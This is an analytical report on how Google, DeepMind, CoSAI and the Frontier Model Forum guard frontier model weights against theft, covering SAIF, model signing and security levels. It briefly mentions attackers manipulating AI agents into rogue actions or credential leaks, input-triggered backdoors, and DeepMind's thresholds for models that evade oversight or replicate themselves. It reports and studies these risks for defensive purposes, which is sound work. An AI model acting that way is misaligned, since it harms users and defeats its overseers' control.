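Google extended SAIF to AI agents in 2025. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) set out the reasoning in May, and *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0 on 6 October. Its three principles are that agents must have well-defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. Google also gave the Risk Map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, the industry group it helped found.

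Google's *Focus on Agents* adds a second map, which follows an agent from the instructions it receives, through its planning and use of tools, to the answer it displays. It covers two risks. Rogue actions are things an agent does that its user did not intend, by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. Sensitive data disclosure is the leak of private information, such as emails, internal documents or source code. Google recommends that users approve an agent's important actions, that agents have only the permissions they need, and that logs record what agents do and why.

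SAIF 2.0 added no protection specifically for stored weights. Google does not link any of the agent controls to model exfiltration, including agent observability, which it marks as new. In the agent material, Google uses "exfiltration" to mean the theft of users' and companies' data. Kotsovinos and Flynn mention "state-backed attackers" as people who use AI to attack others, not as people who might steal it.

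The agent controls could still help protect weights indirectly. Google warns that agents can reveal credentials and access keys that people have trusted them with. If an engineer gives a coding agent access to the company's model-training systems, a state service could try to manipulate the agent instead of hijacking the engineer's account. Strict permissions would limit what the agent could reach, and good logs would help investigators work out what had happened. A developer would have to choose to apply the controls to weights, because Google presents them mainly as protection for people who use agents.

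## What the Coalition for Secure AI has worked on

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that publishes free guidance and tools for securing AI systems. Google and 13 other organisations launched it at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had been putting the group together for a year. They called SAIF "just the first step" and argued that companies needed a forum to put any such framework into practice. In 2025, Google gave CoSAI its Risk Map data.

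### Members and scope

The coalition's founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. Several of these founders had frontier model weights to protect.

CoSAI had more than 30 partners two months later, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024), and more than 45 by July 2025, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). Meta has since joined as a premier sponsor. But most of the newcomers use AI or sell security products rather than train frontier models. They include the accounting firm EY, the computer accessory maker Logitech and the legal AI company Harvey.

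OASIS Open, an international standards body, hosts CoSAI. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, each sponsor has one vote on the governing board, which approves official publications. The board's co-chairs are from Google and Cisco, and the technical committee's co-chairs are from IBM and Anthropic. Google therefore has a lot of influence over CoSAI but cannot decide alone what CoSAI publishes.

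In the launch statement, OASIS Open (2024) listed model theft first among the risks that CoSAI would focus on, ahead of data poisoning, prompt injection, large-scale abuse and inference attacks, which extract private information from a model. In the charter, CoSAI (2024) also put "stealing the model" first, the same phrase Google had used to launch SAIF a year earlier. The charter excludes content safety, including misinformation, bias and the use of AI to write malware.

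Weight theft was therefore within CoSAI's scope on any reasonable reading. However, neither document mentions weights or state attackers, and neither defines theft, so it is unclear whether the founders meant copying the weights, distillation or both.

### The four workstreams

CoSAI started with three workstreams and later added a fourth, on AI agents.

Members of the supply chain workstream want organisations to be able to find out who trained a model, whether they did so securely, and whether anyone has altered it since. They are extending SLSA, a framework for recording how developers built a piece of software, to AI models. This mainly helps companies that get their models from someone else and worry about using an insecure or altered one. It helps less with a frontier developer's worry that someone will steal its model.

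The defenders' workstream helps security teams decide what to invest in as AI models get better at hacking. Its planned output includes teaching material on how AI finds software flaws and advice on setting up AI red teams. This work could help a frontier developer as much as any other company, since a thief may use AI to break in, but it is not specifically about protecting model weights.

The risk governance workstream is developing a list of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. CoSAI also proposes "responsible scaling policies" as part of this work. Anthropic's policy of that name, which addresses severe risks, includes the ASL-3 security standard, so a CoSAI version could cover how well developers should protect model weights. CoSAI had not listed one among its publications by the summer of 2026.

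The fourth workstream develops secure designs for agents, including updated descriptions of how attackers might exploit them.

### What CoSAI has published

CoSAI promised in its charter to publish a survey paper from each of its three original workstreams by the end of 2024. The first, on supply chains, came out in June 2025 and the second, for defenders, in July. By its second anniversary in July 2026, CoSAI had published nine papers and frameworks.

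| Main subject | Number | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 4 | Design principles (July 2025); connecting models to outside tools (January 2026); autonomous agents working in groups (March 2026); agents' identities and access rights (April 2026) |
| Supply chain | 2 | Risks and controls (June 2025); model signing (September 2025) |
| Defenders' practice | 2 | Adapting security frameworks and setting priorities (July 2025); incident response (October 2025) |
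| Risk governance | 1 | Dividing responsibility for AI security (May 2026) |
| Stored weights | 0 | None |

The count covers the six publications that CoSAI (2026) listed in a review of its second year and three from the summer of 2025. It excludes blog posts, press releases and the Risk Map, which is a tool. Each publication appears once, under its main subject, judged from its contents or CoSAI's description. A publication would count under stored weights if its main purpose were to stop people from copying them.

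In the same review, CoSAI announced three more publications: a maturity model for the integrity of AI files, a paper on zero trust and a second version of its guidance on connecting models to tools. One would add to its work on the supply chain, one to its work on defenders' practice and one to its work on agents. The zero trust paper is the most likely to help protect weights, because zero trust means checking every user and device, even inside a company's own network.

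CoSAI has focused most on agents. Its 2025 principles call for agents that are accountable to people, have strictly limited access and keep records that others can check. These closely resemble the three principles Google later adopted in SAIF 2.0. CoSAI also warns against relying too much on human approval, because people who have to approve everything get tired and stop checking properly. CoSAI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent that notices an outage at 2 a.m., reads the logs and has a proposed fix ready by the time an engineer picks up the phone. An agent with that much access would be useful to someone trying to steal model weights, but the weights are only one of many things it might reach.

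### Theft as a side issue

Counting papers by main subject could miss useful advice on weight theft in a paper about something else. The most likely place for such advice is CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), which covers how developers train, store and serve models. Its eight tables of threats have 36 entries in total, including one about tampering with weights but none about stealing them.

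The insiders in the paper are mostly saboteurs. In one example, poor storage permissions let a malicious insider alter the weights and compromise many applications that depend on them. In another, an insider changes a recently saved checkpoint and then forces the training run to restart from it. Neither insider tries to steal the weights, although someone who can overwrite a checkpoint can often read it too.

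CoSAI recommends strict limits on access to models, logs that reveal any alteration, and the least access necessary for all storage systems. These controls protect weights against both theft and tampering. CoSAI also warns that badly configured cloud systems could give outsiders access to a model's parameters, or weights. But it does not say how few people should have access or how to limit what an authorised person can copy.

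The incident response framework is for security teams dealing with an attack on an AI system. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) lists model theft as one of four examples of threats that older frameworks do not handle well. Good incident response could interrupt a slow theft or stop a second one, but it is much less useful once the thief has a complete copy.

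### How model signing works

Model signing is the CoSAI recommendation that deals most directly with the weights file. A company that downloads a model from a public website wants to know that the file really came from the developer and that nobody has changed it on the way. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which two Google employees helped edit, explains how to check this:

1. The developer computes a hash of each file in the model. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing even one weight gives a different one. For an extremely large file, the developer can hash several portions at once to save time.

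2. The developer puts the hashes into a list called a manifest. It covers the configuration files and other parts as well as the weights, because someone could also change the model's behaviour by swapping one of those.

3. The developer signs the manifest with a secret key. Nobody else can produce the signature without that key, but anyone can check it with a matching public key. CoSAI also describes short-lived certificates, which make a leaked key less useful to an attacker.

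4. The developer publishes the signature in a separate file alongside the model. This works for every model format, so nobody has to redesign the formats to make room for signatures.

5. The recipient decides whether to trust the signer and checks the signature. The recipient then computes fresh hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If they all match, the files are exactly the ones the developer signed.

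CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model, since someone could alter the file after the download.

These checks guard against tampering. Google (2025) warns that an attacker could insert a backdoor that only certain inputs trigger, or hide code in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the file. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

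Signing does not keep a model secret, however. Unlike encryption, it leaves the model file unchanged and adds a second file. The manifest contains only hashes, and the model can run without it. A spy who copies signed weights can therefore use them, and the stolen copy would pass the check because nobody has altered it.

CoSAI lists intellectual property protection among the benefits of signing models, and says signing can help detect unauthorised distribution. But it explains this benefit in terms of impersonation. If a developer signs all its models, nobody else can release a fake and pass it off as one of them.

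A signature could also help after a theft, because an owner who finds an exact copy online could show that it matches an earlier signed manifest. But changing one weight would break the match, and an intelligence service that stole the model would probably not put it online.

Signing does make one kind of theft harder. If a spy slips a model file with hidden code onto a company's servers, the code might copy other models stored there. A company that checks signatures before loading any file could catch the file before the code runs.

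### What happened to Google's Risk Map

The charter kept SAIF separate from CoSAI but allowed Google to contribute parts of it. In September 2025, Google donated SAIF data, including the Risk Map. In OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), Heather Adkins of Google said that organisations of all sizes could now use the principles and practices Google follows to protect its own AI systems.

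Three months earlier, CoSAI had criticised SAIF and frameworks from Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE for concentrating on models already in use and paying too little attention to how developers build them. It considered the gaps critical in three areas, which were checking where a model came from, checking cryptographically for tampering, and addressing the risks of using models from untrusted sources. CoSAI did not list weak protection against weight theft as a critical gap.

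CoSAI now publishes the map as the CoSAI Risk Map in a public code repository, where anyone can suggest changes. It has set up a special interest group to work on the map and promised to keep adding new threats. According to CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, the map underlies all four workstreams and gives organisations a common vocabulary for AI risks.

The donation presumably gave CoSAI Google's entry on model exfiltration, which would be a natural starting point for fuller guidance on protecting weights. OASIS Open did not draw attention to that entry, and its examples of the vulnerabilities that SAIF helps with were data poisoning, prompt injection and tampering with a model's source.

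### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a smaller, non-profit industry group for companies that develop frontier models. It works on serious risks to public safety and national security, and one of its three main tasks is to help members and others share information. In a report on AI and hacking, it compares the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six also belong to CoSAI.

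The Frontier Model Forum published its first security guidance, an *Issue Brief*, on 31 July 2024, 13 days after CoSAI's launch. The *Issue Brief* begins with the need to protect frontier models from "theft and loss" as well as misuse. It recommends that companies encrypt stored weights and their backups, control who has access to them, require at least two administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks, and monitor staff behaviour for signs of an insider threat.

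The brief is more useful against weight theft than CoSAI's work on its main subjects. It includes two-person approval and insider-threat programmes, which are SL3 measures, so it goes well beyond basic security. But it doesn't cover keeping the weights in a single restricted store, limiting outgoing data or using confidential computing.

The brief also does only moderately well on the four tests for such guidance. It names the weights as something to protect but doesn't name nation-states as attackers. It suggests independent audits, which could give outsiders some evidence, but doesn't set a level of protection for auditors to check. The Forum described its recommendations as a starting point that might not suit every company.

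CoSAI wrote in its charter that it wanted to work with the Forum "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts", which might suggest that it left weight theft to the Forum. The Forum's members also have the most to lose from weight theft, while CoSAI aims to help developers "regardless of their experience or budget".

But the charter does not divide the work between the two groups. It mentions four other organisations in the same sentence as the Forum and leaves any cooperation to the working groups. It also names model theft as one of CoSAI's own subjects. The groups' output may differ simply because their members wanted to work on different things.

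The Frontier Model Forum has not published much on the subject since, either. It promised that later briefs would cover securing frontier models in more depth, but its *AI Security Workstream* lists only two recent publications after the first brief, one on using AI for cyber defence (November 2024) and one on distillation (February 2026).

The Forum may be doing more in private. It holds workshops for security staff and AI researchers, and says it carefully manages the risks of sharing sensitive information. It has good reason not to publish everything, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the members have agreed on any defences against states.

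## Google DeepMind's first statements on protecting weights, 2023 and 2024

SAIF, CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum all offer advice to other organisations. In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies to describe their own safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government listed nine areas to cover, one of which was "security controls including securing model weights". Six companies published answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Google had already promised the White House in July 2023 that it would invest in protecting unreleased weights.

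### What DeepMind told the British government

Google DeepMind (2023) expected that as models became more powerful, more people would try to "disrupt, degrade, deceive, and steal them". It argued mainly that Google's security was already excellent. DeepMind developed, trained and stored its models on Google's infrastructure, where central security teams protected them. One team monitored Google's products and systems around the clock and had a group dedicated to insider threats and abuse. Several red teams attacked the company's products and infrastructure to find weaknesses. Security staff also ran penetration tests and sometimes brought in outside experts.

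The insider group is directly relevant to weight theft. But DeepMind was describing security for the whole of Google, and in this part of the answer it used the word "weights" only in the heading. It did not say how many people could access the weights, whether it stored them separately, or what would stop an authorised employee from copying them.

Google DeepMind was more specific in the part of the answer on matching precautions to a model's abilities. It wrote that it was strengthening its defences against "potential exfiltration of model weights that pose significant misuse risks", and explained that strong security keeps dangerous models from spreading irreversibly.

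Google DeepMind was also considering a system of risk categories. Staff would assign a model to a category before training, based on how well they expected it to perform, and then check during training that it was not doing much better than expected. The model would keep its category's protections afterwards unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. DeepMind suggested strict information security as one of the protections for riskier models. Choosing a category before training makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief can steal a checkpoint long before the company releases the model.

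SAIF had only a small part in the answer. Google DeepMind presented it mainly as a way for Google to share what it had learned with other companies. DeepMind called Google's AI red teams a key component of SAIF and said Google had expanded its bug reward programme as part of the framework. That programme was the closest link between SAIF and DeepMind's own weights, since Google had just added a category for model theft to it. DeepMind also said it was exploring how to expand SAIF and Google's other security protocols for frontier models, which suggests it did not think SAIF fully covered those models.

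DeepMind did not name state attackers in its reply, though the British government mentioned them briefly in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, guidance it published the same day. The government told companies to identify the threats they faced, which "may include terrorism or hostile state threats". It also warned that recruiting insiders is an attractive option for attackers, and recommended screening everyone with access to a company's assets according to their role. DeepMind may not have seen this guidance before it replied, but the government had asked specifically about weights, and DeepMind did not indicate which thieves its security could stop.

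### How outside readers judged the answer

For *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, fifteen researchers compared the six companies' answers with the 42 practices in the government's guidance and gave each company up to two points per practice. Google DeepMind scored 75%, level with Microsoft and behind only Anthropic at 82%. It lost points mainly because it had not yet published a policy for handling more capable models, not because of its security. The researchers scored what the companies had written, so a company could score well by describing good practices that it carried out badly.

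Two reviewers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI, disagreed about the answer's quality. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares called it "low-content corporate platitudes". Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, thought DeepMind took security seriously and gave detailed answers about its past work. He also noted that DeepMind often appealed to Google's experience and asked readers to trust the company.

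Gray's reading seems fairer on security, because an insider-threat team and round-the-clock monitoring are more than platitudes. But Google's record of protecting email and search data is only indirect evidence of how well it can protect weights. Researchers need kinds of access to weights that nobody needs to a customer's inbox, so the usual access restrictions may not suit weights.

### The first Frontier Safety Framework

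METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a policy sets out how a developer will keep severe risks from its models acceptably low. DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier AI company to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

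Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk unless the developer takes precautions. To find these levels, DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. DeepMind started with seven CCLs in four fields.

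| Field | What a model at the CCL can do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help an expert develop a new biological threat that could cause a severe incident |
| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
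| Cybersecurity | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure |
| Machine learning research | Greatly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

DeepMind planned to test its models with "early warning evaluations", designed to give warning before a model reached a CCL. It aimed to run them after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines a model's size, its training data, the computing power used and improvements in algorithms. A sixfold increase roughly corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

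A model that passed these tests would need a response plan with two kinds of precautions. Security mitigations prevent people from stealing the weights. Deployment mitigations, such as safety training and filters on requests, prevent people from misusing a model that Google DeepMind has made available. DeepMind treated the two separately because someone with the weights may be able to remove the deployment mitigations.

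The two kinds of precautions also had different deadlines. DeepMind wanted deployment mitigations in place before it deployed a model that had reached a CCL, and security mitigations in place before a model reached one. If the precautions were late, it would pause development or deployment, or use "additional protocols" such as more precise tests. These protocols would let DeepMind continue training while it checked how close the model was to the CCL.

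### The five levels of security

For the security mitigations, Google DeepMind set out five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and said roughly which of RAND's levels each one matched.

| DeepMind's level | Who can reach the raw weights | Main measures | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Anyone whose ordinary permissions allow it | Multifactor authentication, basic access control, secure software development, red-team tests | Not given |
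| 1: Controlled access | Fewer people, for the most valuable models | Locked-down storage for models and checkpoints, separation of development models from production models, reliable records of where models came from | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody acting alone, except the core research team and people with a business need | Changes to the company's machine learning platforms and tools to enforce this rule | 3 to 4 |
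| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers with unilateral access, but only from special workstations | Hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Generally nobody, even with a colleague's approval | Confidential computing on Google's own AI chips, dedicated hardware for training and running valuable models | 5 |

(Some copies appear to give "L3.5" as the RAND level for level 1, but the 5 is a footnote number.)

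Each level makes a hijacked employee account less useful to a spy. At level 2, the account of an engineer outside the core research team would usually not be enough, so the spy would have to target a core researcher. At level 3, the spy would need both that researcher's password and access to one of the special workstations. At level 4, no employee's account could normally read the weights, so the spy would have to find a flaw in the software or hardware that protects them.

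The measures in the table are weaker against a core researcher who decides to help a foreign government. Up to level 3, that researcher may still be able to reach the weights without anyone else's approval. The extra logging might deter the theft or help investigators afterwards, but DeepMind did not include a limit on how much data could leave.

For the same reason, DeepMind's comparison with RAND's levels looks generous. DeepMind used RAND's 2023 interim report because the final study had not come out. In the final study, RAND rules out direct reading of the weights from SL3 upward, whereas DeepMind allowed some staff to read them at a level it considered close to SL4. DeepMind's level 4 relies on confidential computing, which RAND already expects at SL4, and lacks SL5's eight security layers and isolated network. DeepMind's measures may have been examples rather than a complete list, but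 a company that adopted only those in the table would fall well short of the RAND levels listed beside them.

Version 1.0 never mentions states as possible thieves. Its closest reference is at level 4, where Google DeepMind wanted to make flaws hard to find "even for well-funded adversaries". DeepMind also warned that a model able to automate AI research could let anyone with enough computing power develop even more powerful systems, and states are among the few that could afford this. DeepMind compared its top levels with RAND's fourth and fifth, implicitly using a scale designed with state attackers in mind. Version 1.0 was a clear advance on DeepMind's 2023 answer, and it did not depend on SAIF, which it does not mention.

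### No level for any capability

Google DeepMind did not assign a security level to any of the seven CCLs. Under "Future work", it said it would match capabilities to levels once it better understood the risks and how people would use its models. If its tests had shown in 2024 that a model would soon be able to help amateurs attack a power grid, the framework would have allowed either locking down the model's storage at level 1 or building dedicated hardware at level 4, though only level 4 is meant to withstand the most capable attackers.

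Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that stronger security and deployment measures can slow innovation and make a model's abilities less widely available, so DeepMind wanted to weigh the benefits against the risks. They believed that existing models could not yet pose these risks, and aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025. It is reasonable not to set expensive requirements too early, but hardware takes time to design and build, so a company that waits for a warning before choosing level 4 may not reach it in time.

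DeepMind was also still considering whether to alert outside bodies when a model passed the warning tests, and how to involve independent experts. The next version of the framework, in February 2025, added recommended security levels for the CCLs (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### The criticism on LessWrong

The day after the launch, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on the review that gave DeepMind 75%, criticised the framework on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. His main objection in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) was that DeepMind had not committed itself to anything. The document often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". He thought the plans for testing models were reasonable, but pointed out that no test result would trigger a specific precaution. He suspected that DeepMind had rushed the document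 out before the AI summit in Seoul the following week, and had heard that its safety team had more detailed plans.

Stein-Perlman made three criticisms of the security levels:

- They were mostly about which developers could access the weights, and neglected other important defences. He was glad that DeepMind had at least linked them to RAND's more thorough work.
- Some people could reach the weights alone at every level below the top one. Almost a year earlier, in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, the company had called for "two-party control", under which nobody can act without a second person. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Anthropic had not announced that it had succeeded in implementing this. He also thought it mattered more to stop people with access from sending the weights elsewhere than to reduce their number.
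- DeepMind called level 0 the "status quo". He had assumed that Google, with its reputation for excellent security, was already at around level 2 or 3.

The point about commitments is correct, and it matters most for theft by states, because defences against states are the most expensive and the easiest to put off. The criticism of unilateral access also looks sound in light of RAND's final study. The third criticism is less certain. Stein-Perlman assumed that "status quo" meant Google's own security in May 2024, but DeepMind described the level as "industry standard" controls, so it may have meant the security that companies in general had.

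### The reply from DeepMind

A commenter, almost certainly Rohin Shah, answered the criticisms one by one, using "we" when writing about DeepMind's framework. Stein-Perlman credited one of the reply's points to "Rohin" in an edit to another comment, and attributed the same point to a senior DeepMind staff member in a footnote. Shah is the only Rohin among the developers named in the framework's acknowledgements. He and two colleagues later wrote *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), about the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

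Shah said DeepMind preferred to try the framework out before making commitments because the science was at an early stage. He thought Google's leaders took commitments seriously and chose them carefully. DeepMind was already testing its models for dangerous capabilities without a formal commitment, and had published results for Gemini 1.5. He also doubted that Anthropic's two-party control would stop everyone from accessing the weights alone, because a company that rents computers from a cloud provider usually has to trust the provider not to look at the weights.

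Shah explained that the table concentrated on access because DeepMind had asked how to improve its protection against exfiltration. He said it left out many of the measures in RAND's interim report because Google already used them, and gave two examples from RAND's third level, an insider-threat programme and advanced red-teaming. He added that the list was not exhaustive and said, "I don't personally know the details here".

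Shah's reply is good evidence that the table understated Google's security. He helped develop the framework, so he was well placed to know why DeepMind had left measures out. His two examples also fit DeepMind's 2023 answer, which mentioned an insider-threat group and several red teams. Google therefore probably had more than the basic controls listed at level 0, although both accounts come from the same company.

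It is much weaker evidence about how hard the weights were to steal. Shah worked on AI safety rather than running Google's security. He did not say whether the insider programme monitored the researchers who could access the weights, or whether a red team had ever tried to copy them. The red teams DeepMind described in 2023 were Google's own, while SL3 calls for an outside one.

Adopting two measures from RAND's third security level (SL3) also does not put a company at that level. Even full SL3 is not meant to stop a state, and Shah did not claim that Google could stop one.

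## The security levels Google DeepMind recommends for dangerous capabilities

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), published on 4 February 2025, filled the biggest gap in the first version by recommending a security level for every dangerous capability that Google DeepMind thought people might misuse. It also replaced Google DeepMind's own five security levels with RAND's. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still uses a kind of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

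The table describes what a model can do at each Critical Capability Level (CCL). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| What the model can do | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | DeepMind's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources cause severe harm with CBRN weapons | SL2 | SL2 | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
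| Make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper | SL2 | Dropped | Dropped | Cyber defence may improve too, so the net cost of a theft is unclear |
| Greatly help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | 2+ | In 2.0, the same as above. From 3.0, states might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make costly security unnecessary |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | Not included | SL2 | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society can defend itself |
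| Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models. From 3.0, DeepMind adds that the weights matter less than the whole system around them |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far greater capabilities, which could be catastrophic |
| Reason well enough to undermine human control (two levels) | None | None | Replaced | DeepMind called its approach exploratory and suggested monitoring the model's reasoning |

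Full automation of AI research is the only capability for which DeepMind recommends a security level that RAND designed to stop a state. DeepMind first mentioned states as possible thieves in version 3.0, and only in the entry on cyberattacks.

The security levels have hardly changed, but the thresholds that trigger them have become vaguer. In version 2.0, a model reached the CCL for high-impact cyberattacks if it cut their cost at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. For faster AI development, Google DeepMind gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. It removed both figures in version 3.0, although Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that they had "sharpened" the definitions. Without the figures, the company has more discretion over whether a model has reached a CCL, and therefore whether the security level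 applies.

Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. One is a milder version of the CBRN threshold. The other replaced the two levels on undermining human control and covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight. DeepMind recommends no specific security level for either.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the level for its three misuse areas (CBRN, cyber and manipulation) from SL2 to its own "Security Level 2+". This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. DeepMind gives six examples of what the extra measures "may include", so it does not strictly require any of them:

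- Dedicated insider risk teams look for employees who are stealing or who have come under pressure from someone outside. This is the measure most directly aimed at a bribed engineer.
- Background checks and identity verification, for staff with sensitive access, make it harder for a spy to get a job under a false name. They are less useful against an honest employee whom someone bribes or threatens years later.
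- Reviews of training data look for signs of tampering. They can reveal an attempt to plant a backdoor in a model, but they don't stop anyone from copying it.
- Sandboxes confine the processing of untrusted inputs. If a file from outside contains hostile code, the sandbox should keep that code away from the weights.
- Advanced red-teaming simulates well-resourced attackers, including advanced persistent threat groups. These are skilled hackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time, and many of them work for states.
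- Threat hunting means searching for intruders who have not set off an alarm. DeepMind pairs it with a team that can respond at any hour, which could interrupt a slow theft before the thief has a complete copy.

Google probably had many of these measures already, judging by its 2023 answer to the British government. Elsewhere in version 3.1, DeepMind describes background checks and access restrictions as "baseline controls" against employees who might misuse a model. Writing the measures down is still useful because it makes them harder to abandon quietly.

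Security Level 2+ is better than SL2, but its main weakness is that it is meant to stop much the same attackers as SL3 without all of SL3's defences. DeepMind does not list measures to prevent "unilateral access" until SL3. At 2+, an employee might therefore still be able to copy the weights without anyone else's approval, and the company would depend on its insider risk team to notice.

DeepMind also kept its old reasons when it raised the level. In the CBRN entry, it still says that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a threat at the level of OC3 groups. That is an argument for SL2, and it assumes that whoever steals the weights will also be the one who uses them. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to a terrorist who could never have broken in. A state could also steal them for its own purposes and then lose control of its copy.

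A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considered Security Level 2+ especially valuable because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to frontier AI companies. Google did little to publicise the change. Version 3.1 was the only edition without a press release, and the short note Google added to the post by Flynn and colleagues mentions the new tracked levels but not the higher security standard.

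### SAIF as the means and RAND as the goal

Version 3.1 is the first edition of the FSF to mention SAIF. Google DeepMind writes that it uses SAIF and Google's common security infrastructure to implement "state-of-the-art security mitigations". It describes SAIF as building security into every layer of Google's AI systems, from data to applications, and lists the six elements. Google intends to use SAIF, among other measures, to reach the RAND security levels that the FSF sets as goals.

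Google did not design SAIF for this purpose. The SAIF guide names no state attackers and sets no level of protection, so an engineer could not use it to work out what SL4 requires beyond SL3, or how protecting a model that automates AI research should differ from protecting a customer service chatbot. The security infrastructure is probably more useful, since it includes controls such as requiring a colleague's approval for certain sensitive actions, but DeepMind does not say which controls apply at which level.

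DeepMind also adopts RAND's levels only in part. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, a given security level means controls "generally aligned" with RAND's level of the same number. All three versions adopt RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures, which RAND calls benchmarks. DeepMind defends this by quoting RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a complete standard.

That is a reasonable defence. Google designs its own AI chips and data centres, so it may have better ways to meet a goal than the ones RAND listed, and some of RAND's measures will go out of date. But an auditor could check the benchmarks more easily than anything else. RAND's SL3 calls for keeping the weights in a single restricted store and having several people approve a full copy. DeepMind could decide it had reached level 3 without doing either, as long as it believed other measures served the same goal, and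 outsiders would find that judgement very hard to assess.

DeepMind describes its own version of each higher level in a footnote. SL3 may add measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. SL4 may add measures to isolate the weights, improve data centre security and leave attackers fewer ways in. Neither footnote includes a number, such as how many people may have access or how much data may leave in a year.

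DeepMind also asks for less evidence about security than about deployment. Before it releases a model that has reached a CCL, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For security, DeepMind mentions only penetration testing and "other kinds of assessments".

### What DeepMind's researchers wrote about weights

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues gave a fuller account of how to protect weights in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper sets out DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think a thief's most likely immediate target is the finished weights, but in principle they also want to protect the model's architecture and every stage of development. They propose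 three layers of defence.

The first is to restrict access. Many people end up with access to a large model's weights because many teams help build it. The researchers would give access only to people who need it, and only while they need it. A dedicated team would continuously monitor how people use their access, to find permissions the company can remove and signs that someone is manipulating an employee.

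The second layer hardens the systems that handle the weights. Other software would reach the model only through a narrow interface, where the company could watch for attempts to take the weights out. If researchers can do their ordinary work through such interfaces, fewer need direct access to the weights. Google DeepMind also warns that someone could gradually recover approximate weights through a model's public interface, and suggests limiting queries if this proves to be a realistic threat.

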